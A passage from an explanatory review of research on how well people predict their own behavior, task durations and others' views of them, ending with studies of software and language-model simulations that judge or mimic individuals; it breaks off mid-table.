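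It is also unclear why asking people to predict their behavior changes it. Sherman suggested that when people predict they will do something, they imagine doing it, along with reasons for it, which makes it easier to do later. But Wood and colleagues found little support for an explanation based on mentally simulating the behavior, or for several others, including the discomfort of acting against one's own prediction.

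The effect complicates comparisons of self and observer accuracy. If the question about daffodils led a few students to buy one, then fewer than 43 percent would have bought one unprompted, and their original forecasts were even further from their normal behavior. A question that makes people more likely to do what they said can also raise the correlation between self-predictions and behavior. Some of the advantage of self-predictions in telling voters from nonvoters could come from this, although an effect as small as the reviews suggest would not add much.

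### The next twelve months

Most of these studies concern a single, socially desirable act. Wessels, Zimmermann and Leising (2020), in *Who knows best what the next year will hold for you?*, asked about a broad range of life experiences, such as how many new friendships a person would form. They collected judgments from 189 targets and 1,352 informants of three kinds, including people the targets had nominated. The judges forecast the experiences directly and also rated the target on the Big Five and on narrower traits such as sociability. About a year later, the targets and their nominated informants reported what had happened.

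The targets' direct forecasts were by far the most accurate, followed by those of the informants they had nominated. Personality ratings also predicted the year's events, but less well, and narrower qualities predicted them better than broad traits. In research on grades and job performance, one observer's trait ratings usually predicted better than self-ratings, but those studies never asked people to forecast anything. A woman who rates herself as moderately sociable may also know that she is about to move to a city where she has no friends, and she can use that knowledge in a direct forecast.

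As in Shrauger and colleagues' six-month study, the method may have favored the targets, because they helped to report the outcomes they had predicted. The nominated informants, who were second in accuracy, also helped to report them. Adding a second reporter improves the method, but friends often learn how someone's year went from that person. Wessels and colleagues describe the predictive power of all these judgments as moderate.

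In their study, informants' direct forecasts were more accurate the better they knew the target, and more positively biased the more they liked the target. A best friend may therefore have a good idea of which things are most likely to happen to someone next year, but still expect too many pleasant ones.

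## Predicting how long one's own tasks will take

The outside view is especially useful when people estimate how long a job will take. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published as an article in 1979), Kahneman and Tversky observed that scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even after many earlier ones have run late. They called this the planning fallacy. An author whose last five books each ran a year late commits it if she confidently promises the sixth for next spring, because she knows her record and doesn't apply it. A first-time author who expects to write a book in a year and takes two has only made a bad guess, because she has no record to apply.

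Kahneman and Tversky thought wishful thinking explained some underestimates of how long a task will take, but not all, since people also underestimate when they are penalized for it. Their main explanation was that planners concentrate on the job at hand (the inside view) and neglect how similar jobs turned out (the outside view).

Suppose Priya has to write a paper. Taking the inside view, she allows 4 days for reading, 5 for analysis, 6 for writing and 3 for revision, for a total of 18 days. Taking the outside view, she looks up her last five papers, which took 14 days instead of the planned 10, 18 instead of 12, 26 instead of 20, 14 instead of 8, and 31 instead of 20. On average they took 1.5 times as long as planned, so she should expect this one to take 27 days. The smallest overrun was 30 percent and the largest 75 percent, which gives a range of about 23 to 32 days.

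Priya's plan may have no obvious mistakes. If ten things could each delay her, and each has only a 5 percent chance of happening, she can reasonably ignore any one of them. But if they are independent, the chance that none happens is .95¹⁰, or about .60, so she has about a 40 percent chance of at least one delay. The record already includes such delays, so she doesn't need to guess what they will be.

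### Theses, essays and bicycles

In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honors theses at the University of Waterloo and asked when they would hand them in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. Four students still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Only 30 percent of all 37 finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

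The students' predictions were off by 22.6 days on average, and almost all of that error came from underestimating, since they finished an average of 21.6 days later than predicted. But their predictions correlated .77 with the actual times, so students who predicted longer times generally took longer. Like the people in the exercise example, they had a large mean-level bias and a high accuracy correlation. Buehler and colleagues didn't ask supervisors or friends for forecasts, so the study doesn't show whether an observer who knew how many chapters remained could have ranked the students just as well.

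In the second study, about a hundred students each named a school project and a private one, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. They finished the school projects in 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and the private ones in 9.2 instead of 5.0. The researchers told half of the students that they were testing the accuracy of the predictions. These students were as optimistic as the others, which counts against the idea that people give early dates just to make a good impression. On average, students were 74 percent certain of meeting their predicted dates for school projects, but they met 37 percent of them.

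Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud as they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts concerned plans for the project, 3 percent possible problems, and 7 percent past projects, nearly all of which had gone well. The students also explained one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. Judges who read the explanations rated the students' reasons for their own lateness as more temporary and more specific to that project than their reasons for the friend's. A student who blames a late essay on a broken printer has no reason to expect the next one to be late. However, the students chose which occasions to describe and may have remembered unusual ones.

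An observer who knew only these students' deadlines could have ranked them well by finishing time. In the think-aloud study, finishing times correlated .91 with the deadlines and .81 with the students' own predictions. In the study of school and private projects, finishing times correlated .82 with the deadlines for the 62 school projects that had them, but only .36 with the students' predictions across all school projects. The students underestimated how much the deadline would determine when they did the work.

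### Actors and observers on the same assignment

For the last two studies, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. The computer recorded when each student finished. Before predicting, one group described how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. A second group also worked out what date this implied for the tutorial and described how they might come to finish on that date. A control group predicted first and answered questions about the past afterward.

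The researchers then recruited 123 observers and assigned each a student from the control group. Every observer learned the student's sex, age, major, instructions, deadline and prediction. Some also read the thoughts the student had written while predicting, some read the student's account of past assignments, and some read both.

| Who made the forecast | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss, in days | Finished by the predicted time | Correlation with actual time |
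|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, control group | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% | .60 |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% | .62 |
| Students who also applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% | .75 |
| Observers given the student's thoughts | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 66% | .51 |
| Observers given the past record | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% | .64 |
| Observers given both | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 71% | .59 |

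The observers were more pessimistic than the students, but no more accurate. The students finished 1.3 days later than they predicted and 1.7 days earlier than the observers predicted. The observers' average error was larger, though not significantly, and their predictions correlated with the actual times about as well as the students' did. Which prediction is more useful depends on the consequences of being wrong. For booking a room for the day after the work is done, an observer's prediction is safer, because the student will probably still be working on the date the student gives.

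Neither set of correlations is much evidence of private knowledge. The observers also knew the deadline, and by the study's figures, a forecast based on the deadline alone would have correlated about .60 with the finishing times of all 123 students. That is as high as the correlation for the control students' own predictions.

Observers were pessimistic partly because they looked at different evidence. Nearly half of them mentioned the student's past, compared with 2 percent of the control students, and they mentioned possible problems about four times as often. But the student's past was misleading in this case. Students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, which implied they would take about nine days on average, but they took about seven. Buehler and colleagues don't know why. The students may have found an hour's tutorial easier to fit in than their usual assignments,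 or they may have remembered themselves as worse procrastinators than they were.

Recalling their past record changed the students' own predictions only when they had to apply it to the tutorial. Students who merely recalled it were as optimistic as those who hadn't. Students who applied it predicted more cautiously. Their overestimates and underestimates balanced out, so they were right on average, but their individual predictions missed by as much as the other students' did.

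### When observers do no better

An observer who reads a person's plan may share some of that person's optimism. Observers who read only the student's thoughts predicted 8.0 days, compared with about 8.7 for those who read the record. This small difference was significant only on a lenient one-tailed test. All the observers had also seen the student's own prediction, and their forecasts correlated with it at about .6, so they may have taken the student's date and added a few days. It is unclear how accurate they would have been without seeing that prediction.

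Wanting a task finished early is also a likely cause of optimism. In a 1997 study by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald, people who expected a tax refund predicted that they would file their taxes sooner than people who didn't, but they filed no sooner. Observers who want the task finished early, such as a client waiting for a contractor, may therefore be no more realistic than the person doing the work.

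Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, list five earlier studies that compared forecasts by the people doing a task (actors) with forecasts by observers. In two of them, including the one by Buehler and colleagues, actors were more optimistic than observers. The other three found no difference in bias. In one of those three, Jørgensen asked software professionals how long a project would take, and those who were going to work on it forecast more accurately than those who weren't.

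Roy and colleagues seated each of 108 pairs of students at a table so that observers could see the actor and the task instead of reading about them. They flipped a coin to decide which student would work and which would watch. Some actors counted out 250 sheets of paper, and others circled the spelling errors in a one-page story. In some pairs, both students predicted how long the actor would take. In others, both estimated how long the actor had just taken. Actors and observers both tended to underestimate the counting task (a median of 6.8 minutes, estimated at 5) and overestimate the spelling task (3.8 minutes, estimated at 4.1), so doing the task oneself did not cause the bias.

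These results are compatible with those of Buehler and colleagues because the two teams asked about different things. The tutorial took about an hour, so students who missed their date by days were mostly wrong about when they would do it. Their forecasts depended on their intentions, which people also overweight when they predict whether they will vote or give blood. Intentions matter much less when someone is about to start counting paper, and an observer can judge how long the job will take about as well as the person doing it.

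People can also try to look at their own tasks as an observer would. In 2012 Buehler, Griffin and two other psychologists asked people to picture themselves doing an upcoming task, either through their own eyes or as an onlooker. Those who took the onlooker's viewpoint predicted that they would finish later, which reduced the bias. People who do this still know their own plans and hopes, so it only partly reproduces an observer's position.

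### Whether people misremember the past

In 2005 Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie argued that people underestimate how long tasks will take because they remember past tasks as shorter than they were. A man who remembers his last three drives to the airport as taking 40 minutes each, when they really took 55, will allow 40 minutes for the next one and be late, even though he consulted his experience. The planning fallacy account holds instead that people remember well enough how long things took but ignore it when predicting.

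Several experiments support this account. Roy and Christenfeld's *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007) found similar bias in estimates of past and future durations, and the tendency to underestimate disappeared when the task was new to people. Their *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (2008) found that people tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when they remembered and when they predicted. Optimism would not explain the overestimates for short tasks.

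Correcting people's memories also helps. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long they had actually taken on a similar task, such as counting paper or writing an essay, before they predicted the next one. According to Michael Roy's *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014), this is one of the few treatments that have both reduced bias and made predictions more accurate. The students who applied their remembered habits to the tutorial became less biased but no more accurate. They had only a general impression to work with, not a measured time.

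The tutorial study is also the clearest evidence that people don't underestimate tasks only because they remember past ones as shorter than they were. Students remembered finishing about a day before their deadlines but predicted that they would finish this assignment about four days early, so they must have set their memories aside. Griffin and Buehler disputed the memory account in a 2005 comment, and Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie replied, acknowledging in their title that memory bias coexists with the planning fallacy. The memory account fits estimates of minutes spent working, and the planning fallacy fits dates of completion. A student can make both mistakes about one essay if she expects it to take six hours when it needs nine, and expects to start on Monday but starts on Thursday.

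Buehler, Griffin and Peetz (2010) and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) review the evidence that people underestimate how long projects will take. But results for short and new tasks show that this isn't always true, and results for large projects vary too. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, from the project managers' association PMI, found that many public and private projects underperform, but one of its two sets of projects showed little or no planning fallacy.

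### Reference class forecasting

Forecasters who use reference class forecasting start from what happened in comparable projects, a strategy that the article *Backward planning* lists among several that get around overly optimistic plans. Kahneman and Tversky set out a version in five steps:

1. Choose a class of similar cases.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including the average and the spread.
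3. Make an intuitive estimate for the present case.
4. Judge how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes before.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average, and move it further the less well they have predicted.

Priya's reference class is her last five papers, which overran by 50 percent on average. She feels the new paper will overrun by only 10 percent. Suppose her hunches vary about as much as the actual overruns and have correlated .3 with them in the past. Her corrected forecast is then an overrun of 50 + .3 × (10 − 50) = 38 percent, or about 25 days. It would be 27 days if the correlation were zero and 20 if it were perfect.

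The first step, choosing which past cases to use for comparison, is often the hardest. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher predicting a book's sales could compare it with books by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The author's earlier books are a close match but may be too few to give a reliable average, which a broader class would provide, though its books may have little in common with this one. For projects that seem unlike anything before them, Kahneman and Tversky suggest forecasting the percentage by which costs will exceed the budget instead of the cost itself, because overruns are easier to compare across different projects.

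When they proposed the procedure, nobody had evaluated it systematically. Roy's 2014 article cites two later studies of software development in which people estimated more accurately how long a project would take when they used recorded times from similar projects. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker when people have to recall past times from memory, as the students did for the tutorial.

### Developers and AI tools

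Sometimes neither the person doing the work nor an outside expert has a good record to consult. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on familiar open-source software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that the tools would cut the time they needed by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when allowed to use them. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent saving and machine learning researchers 38 percent.

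After finishing the work, the programmers still mistakenly believed that the tools had saved them 20 percent of their time. This fits the idea that people misjudge past durations, but the programmers had to do more than recall how long a task had taken. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, although neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought the true savings were probably larger. The experiment required programmers to do some tasks without AI, so some had refused to take part, and others had held back the tasks on which they expected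 AI to help most.

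## How well people know what others think of them

People know what they intend when they forecast their own choices or working times, but they have no such advantage in judging what others think of them, because the observers are the ones who know their own views. A meta-perception is a person's belief about how someone else sees them, and meta-accuracy is how well such beliefs match others' actual views.

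Knowing one's reputation is different from knowing one's traits. Nadia, the worrier whose colleagues think she is calm, knows that she is anxious, but she is wrong about her reputation if she assumes that her colleagues have noticed. A man who constantly interrupts people may mistakenly think he is a good listener and still know that his friends disagree.

Reputation is also easier to check than a trait, because a researcher can ask a man's friends whether they find him agreeable, though their answers may be too polite.

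### The parts of a rating

A woman may know what people in general think of her without knowing what her sister thinks. Researchers separate these two kinds of knowledge with the social relations model, which Kenny and Lawrence La Voie described in 1984. Like Cronbach's analysis of judges' errors, it splits scores into parts:

rating = group mean + perceiver effect + target effect + relationship effect

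The perceiver effect is how far above or below average the rater rates people in general. The target effect is how far above or below average people rate the target. The relationship effect is what remains after accounting for these two. It reflects how this rater sees this target in particular, but it also contains noise unless researchers collect several ratings from each rater.

In an invented example, three interviewers rate the confidence of three applicants from 1 to 9.

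| Interviewer | Ida | Jon | Kim | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Sam | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tess | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Average received | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The group mean is 5. Ruth's perceiver effect is +1, Tess's is −1, and Ida's target effect is +2. Ruth's expected rating of Ida is therefore 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, and Tess's is 5 − 1 + 2 = 6. Both gave Ida a 7, so the relationship effect is −1 for Ruth, who rated Ida lower than expected, and +1 for Tess, who rated her higher.

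Now suppose the applicants guess their ratings. Ida expects a 6 from everyone, Jon a 5 and Kim a 4. Their average guesses correlate perfectly with their average ratings, so their general meta-accuracy, or knowledge of how others see them overall, is 1.0. But they have no dyadic meta-accuracy, which is knowledge of how one person's view of them differs from another's. Jon, for example, doesn't know that Ruth rated him much higher than Sam did.

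Applicants can also have perfect dyadic meta-accuracy without knowing who did well overall. Suppose Ida expects 4 from Ruth, 5 from Sam and 6 from Tess, while Jon expects 6, 4 and 5 from them, and Kim expects 5, 6 and 4. Each applicant's guesses average 5, so they don't reflect who did well overall, but each guess differs from 5 by exactly the relationship effect.

### Reputation and individual opinions

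In *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, Kenny and DePaulo (1993) applied the model to eight studies of 569 students. Some students lived together in dormitories, fraternities or sororities. Others were strangers who met for short conversations, group discussions, mock dates or mock job interviews. The students rated one another and guessed the ratings they would receive.

| Average correlation | General meta-accuracy | Dyadic meta-accuracy |
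|---|---|---|
| Traits | .51 | .13 |
| Liking | .47 | .18 |

Students knew fairly well how others saw them overall, but knew little about how particular people's views of them differed. Noise explains some of the gap, because a single person's rating is noisier than a group's shared view. But in the few studies where Kenny and DePaulo could remove the noise, knowledge of these differences (dyadic meta-accuracy) was still mostly low.

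The students' guesses were too uniform to be accurate about individuals. Perceiver effects accounted for 55 percent of the variation in guesses, compared with 26 percent of the variation in students' ratings of one another. In other words, students thought they made much the same impression on everyone. They also made almost no allowance for harsh and lenient judges, although some raters were harsher than others. Kenny and DePaulo suspect that people may know someone is a harsh judge but still believe that she views them favorably.

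Kenny and DePaulo concluded that people mostly assume others see them as they see themselves. Students' guesses about how others generally saw them correlated .87 on average with their self-views, after a correction for noise. This is the opposite of sociologist Charles Cooley's 1902 theory of the "looking-glass self," in which people learn who they are from how others react to them. Kenny and DePaulo think Cooley's account may still hold for children.

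People can correctly judge what others think of them without relying on others' reactions. In the studies that measured social anxiety, anxious students generally expected to make a poor impression. In the two studies where Kenny and DePaulo could check this expectation, others rated anxious students less favorably (a correlation of −.32 in both).

People can guess what others think of them by projecting their self-view, but they may also watch their own behavior and work out how it must look to others. In a 1975 experiment, women received feedback on their performance in front of an observer. They thought the feedback had changed the observer's opinion of them, but it had not changed their opinion of themselves. If they had only projected their self-view, they would have expected the observer's opinion to stay the same.

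People also guess who likes them by assuming that the people they like will like them back. Across the studies, how much students liked someone correlated .56 with how much they thought that person liked them, but only .21 with how much that person actually liked them. The assumption leads to accurate guesses when liking is mutual. Among students who had lived together for eight weeks, the correlation between two people's liking for each other was .53, and the correlation between guessed and actual liking (dyadic meta-accuracy) was .43. In the mock job interviews, where liking was not mutual, dyadic meta-accuracy was about zero.

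The assumption that feelings are mutual fails for rivalry. *We Know Who Likes Us, but Not Who Competes Against Us* examined car salespeople and students working on team projects. People tend to compete against those who perform better than they do, and those better performers have less reason to compete back. A salesperson can therefore infer little about who sees him as a rival from whom he competes against.

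Kenny and DePaulo's results may understate how well people can tell what different individuals think of them, because all the raters in a study usually knew the person from the same setting. Carlson and Furr tested this in *Evidence of Differential Meta-Accuracy* (2009) by asking people how their parents, hometown friends and college friends saw them. These groups see different behavior and form different impressions, and people could tell how the impressions differed.

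### Meta-insight

If people only projected, they could still be accurate, because self-views resemble reputations. Let m be a person's guess about her reputation, s her self-view and r her reputation. If the guess contains nothing about the reputation beyond what the self-view contains, then

correlation(m, r) = correlation(m, s) × correlation(s, r)

When people's guesses about how others see them correlate .87 with their self-views, and their self-views correlate .50 with how others actually see them, projecting their self-views onto others would alone produce a meta-accuracy of about .44. Only accuracy beyond that shows that people know how others' views of them differ from their own. Carlson, Vazire and Furr called this knowledge meta-insight in a 2011 paper. According to an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they found that other people's impressions predicted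 the guesses even with self-views held constant.

Elsaadawy, Carlson and Borkenau (2024), in *Are some people more accurate than others about the unique impressions*, measured how much of people's accuracy is meta-insight. Their first sample was 292 American students, each rated by at least three friends, relatives or partners. The second was 208 German students in groups of four who all knew one another. The researchers compared each student's guesses with others' actual impressions across many personality items, after removing what people generally think of anyone.

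| Average slope | American students | German students |
|---|---|---|
| General meta-accuracy | .62 | .61 |
| General, with self-view held constant | .33 | .36 |
| Dyadic meta-accuracy | .10 | .09 |
| Dyadic, with self-view held constant | .10 | .08 |

A slope of .62 means that if a student's friends as a group rated her one point higher on an item, her guess was .62 points higher on average. Holding students' self-views constant cut the slope nearly in half, so much of what people know about their reputation comes from their self-view, but a good part of it is meta-insight. Dyadic meta-accuracy hardly changed, as expected, since a student can't use a single self-view to work out how her sister's opinion differs from her roommate's.

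Students overestimated how similarly different people saw them, even when those people were close to them. On a consistency index with a maximum of 1, the impressions students made on different people scored about .5, while the impressions they thought they made scored .86 in the American sample and .79 in the German one. American students whose guesses varied more from person to person had somewhat higher dyadic meta-accuracy. The German students showed no such pattern, perhaps because the members of each group knew one another from the same setting.

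Some people may be better than others at knowing how opinions of them differ from person to person, which is called dyadic meta-accuracy. Hater and colleagues (2023) studied people who had just met. They differed in general meta-accuracy, which is knowing how others see you on average, but not detectably in dyadic meta-accuracy. Elsaadawy and colleagues found differences in both when people judged what those close to them thought, though the differences in dyadic meta-accuracy were small. None of the Big Five traits predicted who was better at either.

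How confident people are in a particular guess about what others think of them may be a better sign of accuracy than how insightful they consider themselves. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Confidence is key to gauging impressions we make*, some 280 students talked in pairs for five minutes and then guessed how their partners had rated them on 60 qualities. Those who were more confident in their guesses were more accurate. In the choice studies, people who described themselves as insightful were not reliably better at reporting how they chose. The difference may be that confidence in a particular guess reflects the evidence for it, such as a partner who laughed at every joke, which general confidence in one's insight need not do.

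### Underestimating how much others like us

Correlations can't show whether people think their reputation is better or worse than it is. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations*, Boothby and colleagues (2018) measured this by having pairs of strangers talk for five minutes, then rate how much they liked their partner and how much they thought their partner liked them. On seven-point scales, the average liking was 5.82 and the average guess was 5.17. Because every participant was also someone's partner, the average liking given and received must be equal, so participants on average underestimated how much their partners liked them.

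The gap was 1.14 points for the shyest third of participants and a nonsignificant 0.25 points for the least shy third. In another study, pairs talked for as long as they wanted, between 2 and 45 minutes. People who talked longer liked each other more, but they underestimated their partner's liking by about as much as people who talked for less time.

Boothby and colleagues think people are too busy criticizing their own performance to notice signs that their partner likes them. Participants' thoughts about what had shaped their partner's impression of them were more negative than their thoughts about the partner, and this difference statistically accounted for about a quarter of the gap. Two coders watched videos of the first conversations, and their judgments predicted how much people liked each other (slope 0.71) but did not significantly predict how much people thought their partners liked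 them (0.38). But the two slopes differ by only about one standard error, and there were only 15 videos, so this is weak evidence that people missed signs an onlooker could see.

Modesty could explain some of the gap if people hesitate to write that a stranger liked them a lot. Politeness could explain more if people exaggerate to a researcher how much they liked the stranger. The researchers tested for modesty in a study that followed 102 first-year students in shared dormitory suites from September to May. In the last survey, they offered some students a chance to win $100 for accurate guesses, and the offer made no difference. But the gap had already disappeared by then, so there was no error left to correct. The gap had lasted from September through February, which suggests that it is more than nervousness at a first meeting.

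People also often underestimate how favorably others see their traits. Elsaadawy and Carlson summarize six studies for SPSP in which participants guessed how new acquaintances or people close to them rated them on qualities such as honesty, humor and intelligence. They report that 34 percent of participants were accurate and 18 percent overestimated their reputation, so about 48 percent underestimated it. The main exception was extraversion, which people overestimated after meeting someone one-on-one but underestimated after meeting others in a small group. This may be because people notice how little they speak in a group, but have to talk a lot to keep a conversation going with one person.

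Elsaadawy and Carlson suggest that people underestimate how favorably others see them because they project their own, less favorable self-view onto others. Self-views may be less favorable than the views of the friends and relatives in their studies, but Kim and colleagues found almost no difference overall, and strangers rated people less favorably than people rated themselves. Projection should therefore make people overestimate how favorably strangers see them. Elsaadawy and Carlson suggest that people who have just met someone are unsure of the impression they made and guess low out of humility.

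### Thinking that others don't know us

People tend to think they know others better than others know them, which Pronin and colleagues call the illusion of asymmetric insight. In one of the six studies in *You Don't Know Me, but I Know You*, people rated their knowledge of a close friend higher than the friend's knowledge of them. Roommates did the same, especially for private matters such as motives and for negative qualities. One person in a pair may know the other better, but if both believe they do, at least one is wrong.

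The illusion occurs even between strangers. After a brief conversation, they thought they had learned more about their partner than the partner had learned about them. In another study, people completed word fragments such as "g _ _ l" and judged other people's answers to be more revealing than their own.

Pronin and colleagues trace the illusion of asymmetric insight to the introspection illusion, because people think others can't know them without access to their private thoughts and feelings. In *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, Steglich-Petersen and Skipper argue that the causation runs the other way. They propose that people overrate their knowledge of a friend because they interpret ambiguous evidence as confirming what they already believe, and that people underrate what the friend knows about them because they overestimate how much better they know themselves than they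 know others. They rely on existing findings and report no new experiment, so the cause remains unsettled.

### Whether knowing one's reputation corrects blind spots

Asking people how their friends would describe them might reveal blind spots that their self-descriptions miss. *The Validity of Meta-Perceptions as a Measure of Personality*, Carlson's doctoral dissertation, compared these answers, called meta-perceptions, with self-descriptions. The two were equally accurate for most traits and criteria. Meta-perceptions had the clearest advantage in predicting reputation and everyday behavior, and for the traits of extraversion and attractiveness.

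Meta-perceptions can reveal only part of a blind spot, because people base them largely on how they see themselves. If a man's friends rate him two points less considerate than he rates himself, the slope of .33 found for American students implies that his guess about their opinion would be about two-thirds of a point lower than if they shared his view, so he would know that they disagree with him but not by how much.

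People are partly aware of others' unflattering opinions of them. In groups of people who knew each other well, researchers collected self-ratings and peer ratings of traits linked to personality disorders, and asked people how they expected their peers to rate them. For all ten kinds of trait, the expected ratings helped predict the peer ratings beyond what self-ratings could. People had left some of what they knew about their peers' opinions out of their self-ratings, and reported it only when the researchers asked.

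Knowing that others see them differently doesn't necessarily change how people see themselves. Kenny and DePaulo describe a 1982 experiment by Swann and Hill in which someone challenged participants' views of themselves. Participants who could then act in ways that contradicted the challenge kept their self-views, even when they believed the other person remained unconvinced. The illusion of asymmetric insight would make this easier, since someone who thinks others hardly know her has a reason to dismiss what they think of her.

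People are sometimes right to dismiss what others think of them. Nadia would be wrong to conclude that she is calm just because her colleagues think so, since they can't see most of her worrying. A man who interrupts people has less reason to trust himself over his friends, because they hear him do it. Psychologists may also disagree about who learns most easily from others' opinions. *Psychologically Adjusted Persons Are Less Aware of How They Are Perceived*, a study of 52 groups of four acquainted students, found that well-adjusted people knew less about how others saw them, but some other studies have linked better adjustment to more insight.

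## Algorithms as observers of people

Software can judge a person from records such as web activity, diary entries or an interview transcript, whereas a friend relies on what she has seen and remembered. Researchers can score the software's judgments the same way they would score a friend's.

### Facebook Likes

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, used Big Five self-ratings from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item questionnaire. They built statistical models to predict these self-ratings from the volunteers' Facebook Likes, the articles, videos, artists and other items on which they had clicked "Like". Facebook friends also rated the volunteers, using a 10-item questionnaire. The models' predictions correlated .56 with the self-ratings, compared with .49 for the friends' ratings.

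The models were more accurate when people had more Likes. Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015) lists how many Likes the models needed to outperform each kind of human judge.

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Family member | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough to do better than a relative but not a spouse.

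In this comparison, accuracy means agreement with the self-rating, so the result can't show that software judges people more accurately than they judge themselves. The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that software judges people more accurately than their friends do. The researchers trained the models on self-ratings, so the models could learn which Likes go with a certain way of answering questionnaires as well as which go with a trait.

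In the earlier model of reporting habits, a self-rating of sociability loads .5 on real sociability and .5 on a reporting habit. Suppose the software's prediction loads .5 on sociability and .4 on the habit, and a friend's rating loads .6 on sociability and 0 on the habit. The software then agrees with the self-rating better than the friend does (.45 to .30), but the friend agrees better with an audio recording that loads .5 on sociability alone (.30 to .25).

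Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the judgments predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The models' trait scores predicted these outcomes better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings. This is better evidence that the scores reflect something real. However, a trait score computed from Likes may contain information that has little to do with the trait. For example, someone who Likes a party's page reveals her politics directly, whatever her personality.

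### Simulating people from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used a language model to predict people's answers to particular questions. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The researchers then gave the model each person's full transcript and instructed it to answer as that person would. They call each simulation an agent.

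Participants and their agents answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behavior. Participants answered them all again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Someone unsure whether they are "very happy" or "pretty happy" may pick a different one each time, and it would be unfair to count all such changes against their agent.

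Park and colleagues therefore divided the agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On average, participants repeated 81.25 percent of their answers (about 144 of 177), and agents matched 68.85 percent of the original ones (about 122). The normalized accuracy is 68.85/81.25, or .85. This score compares self and observer, with the person's answers on another day representing the self. The agents came fairly close to matching people's own consistency.

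Retest consistency is a useful benchmark, but an observer could predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time, varying randomly from day to day. She gives the same answer on two occasions .9² + .1² = 82 percent of the time, but an observer who always predicts yes is right 90 percent of the time. The observer's normalized accuracy would be .90/.82 = 1.10, so a normalized accuracy of .85 may leave more room for improvement than it seems.

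Random guessing would match 27 percent of answers, for a normalized accuracy of .33. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached .71, so the two-hour interview added .14 to what those four facts could predict. The resulting score of .85 also doesn't mean that the agents knew 85 percent of what there was to know about each person.

On the Big Five, the agents' predictions had an average correlation of .78 with participants' scores. This isn't comparable with the .56 for Facebook Likes because it was calculated across the five traits of each person, like the correlation between Tom's and Mary's ratings. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so an agent that gave everyone the same typical profile would also get a positive correlation. Cronbach would have called this stereotype accuracy.

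A later version of the paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, repeats the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Demographic facts alone gave a Big Five correlation of .73, but the average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. With both the interview and survey answers, the correlation rose to .86 and the error fell to 0.47, so the model learned something about individuals.

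The later version also tested whether the simulations reflected the person or a generic American. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, on 75 percent of answers and with the real person on 61 percent. Simulations given interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64 percent and with the person on 73 percent. Participants agreed with their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time.

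The simulations were much less successful at predicting behavior. Participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, every kind of simulation missed people's choices by an average of .27 to .29, about the same as predicting each game's average choice for everyone (.28). When participants repeated the games, their choices differed by .21. Interviews and surveys, which are self-descriptions, predicted further self-descriptions much better than they predicted what people did with money.

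### Digital twins

Researchers and companies also call simulations of particular people digital twins. The largest test of them, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), used twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and demographics. An earlier test found that the same twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent of participants' own retest accuracy, but it did not compare them with simulations based on demographics alone.

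Peng and colleagues invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their digital twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. They calculated the correlation across people, as most research on friends and spouses does.

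| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
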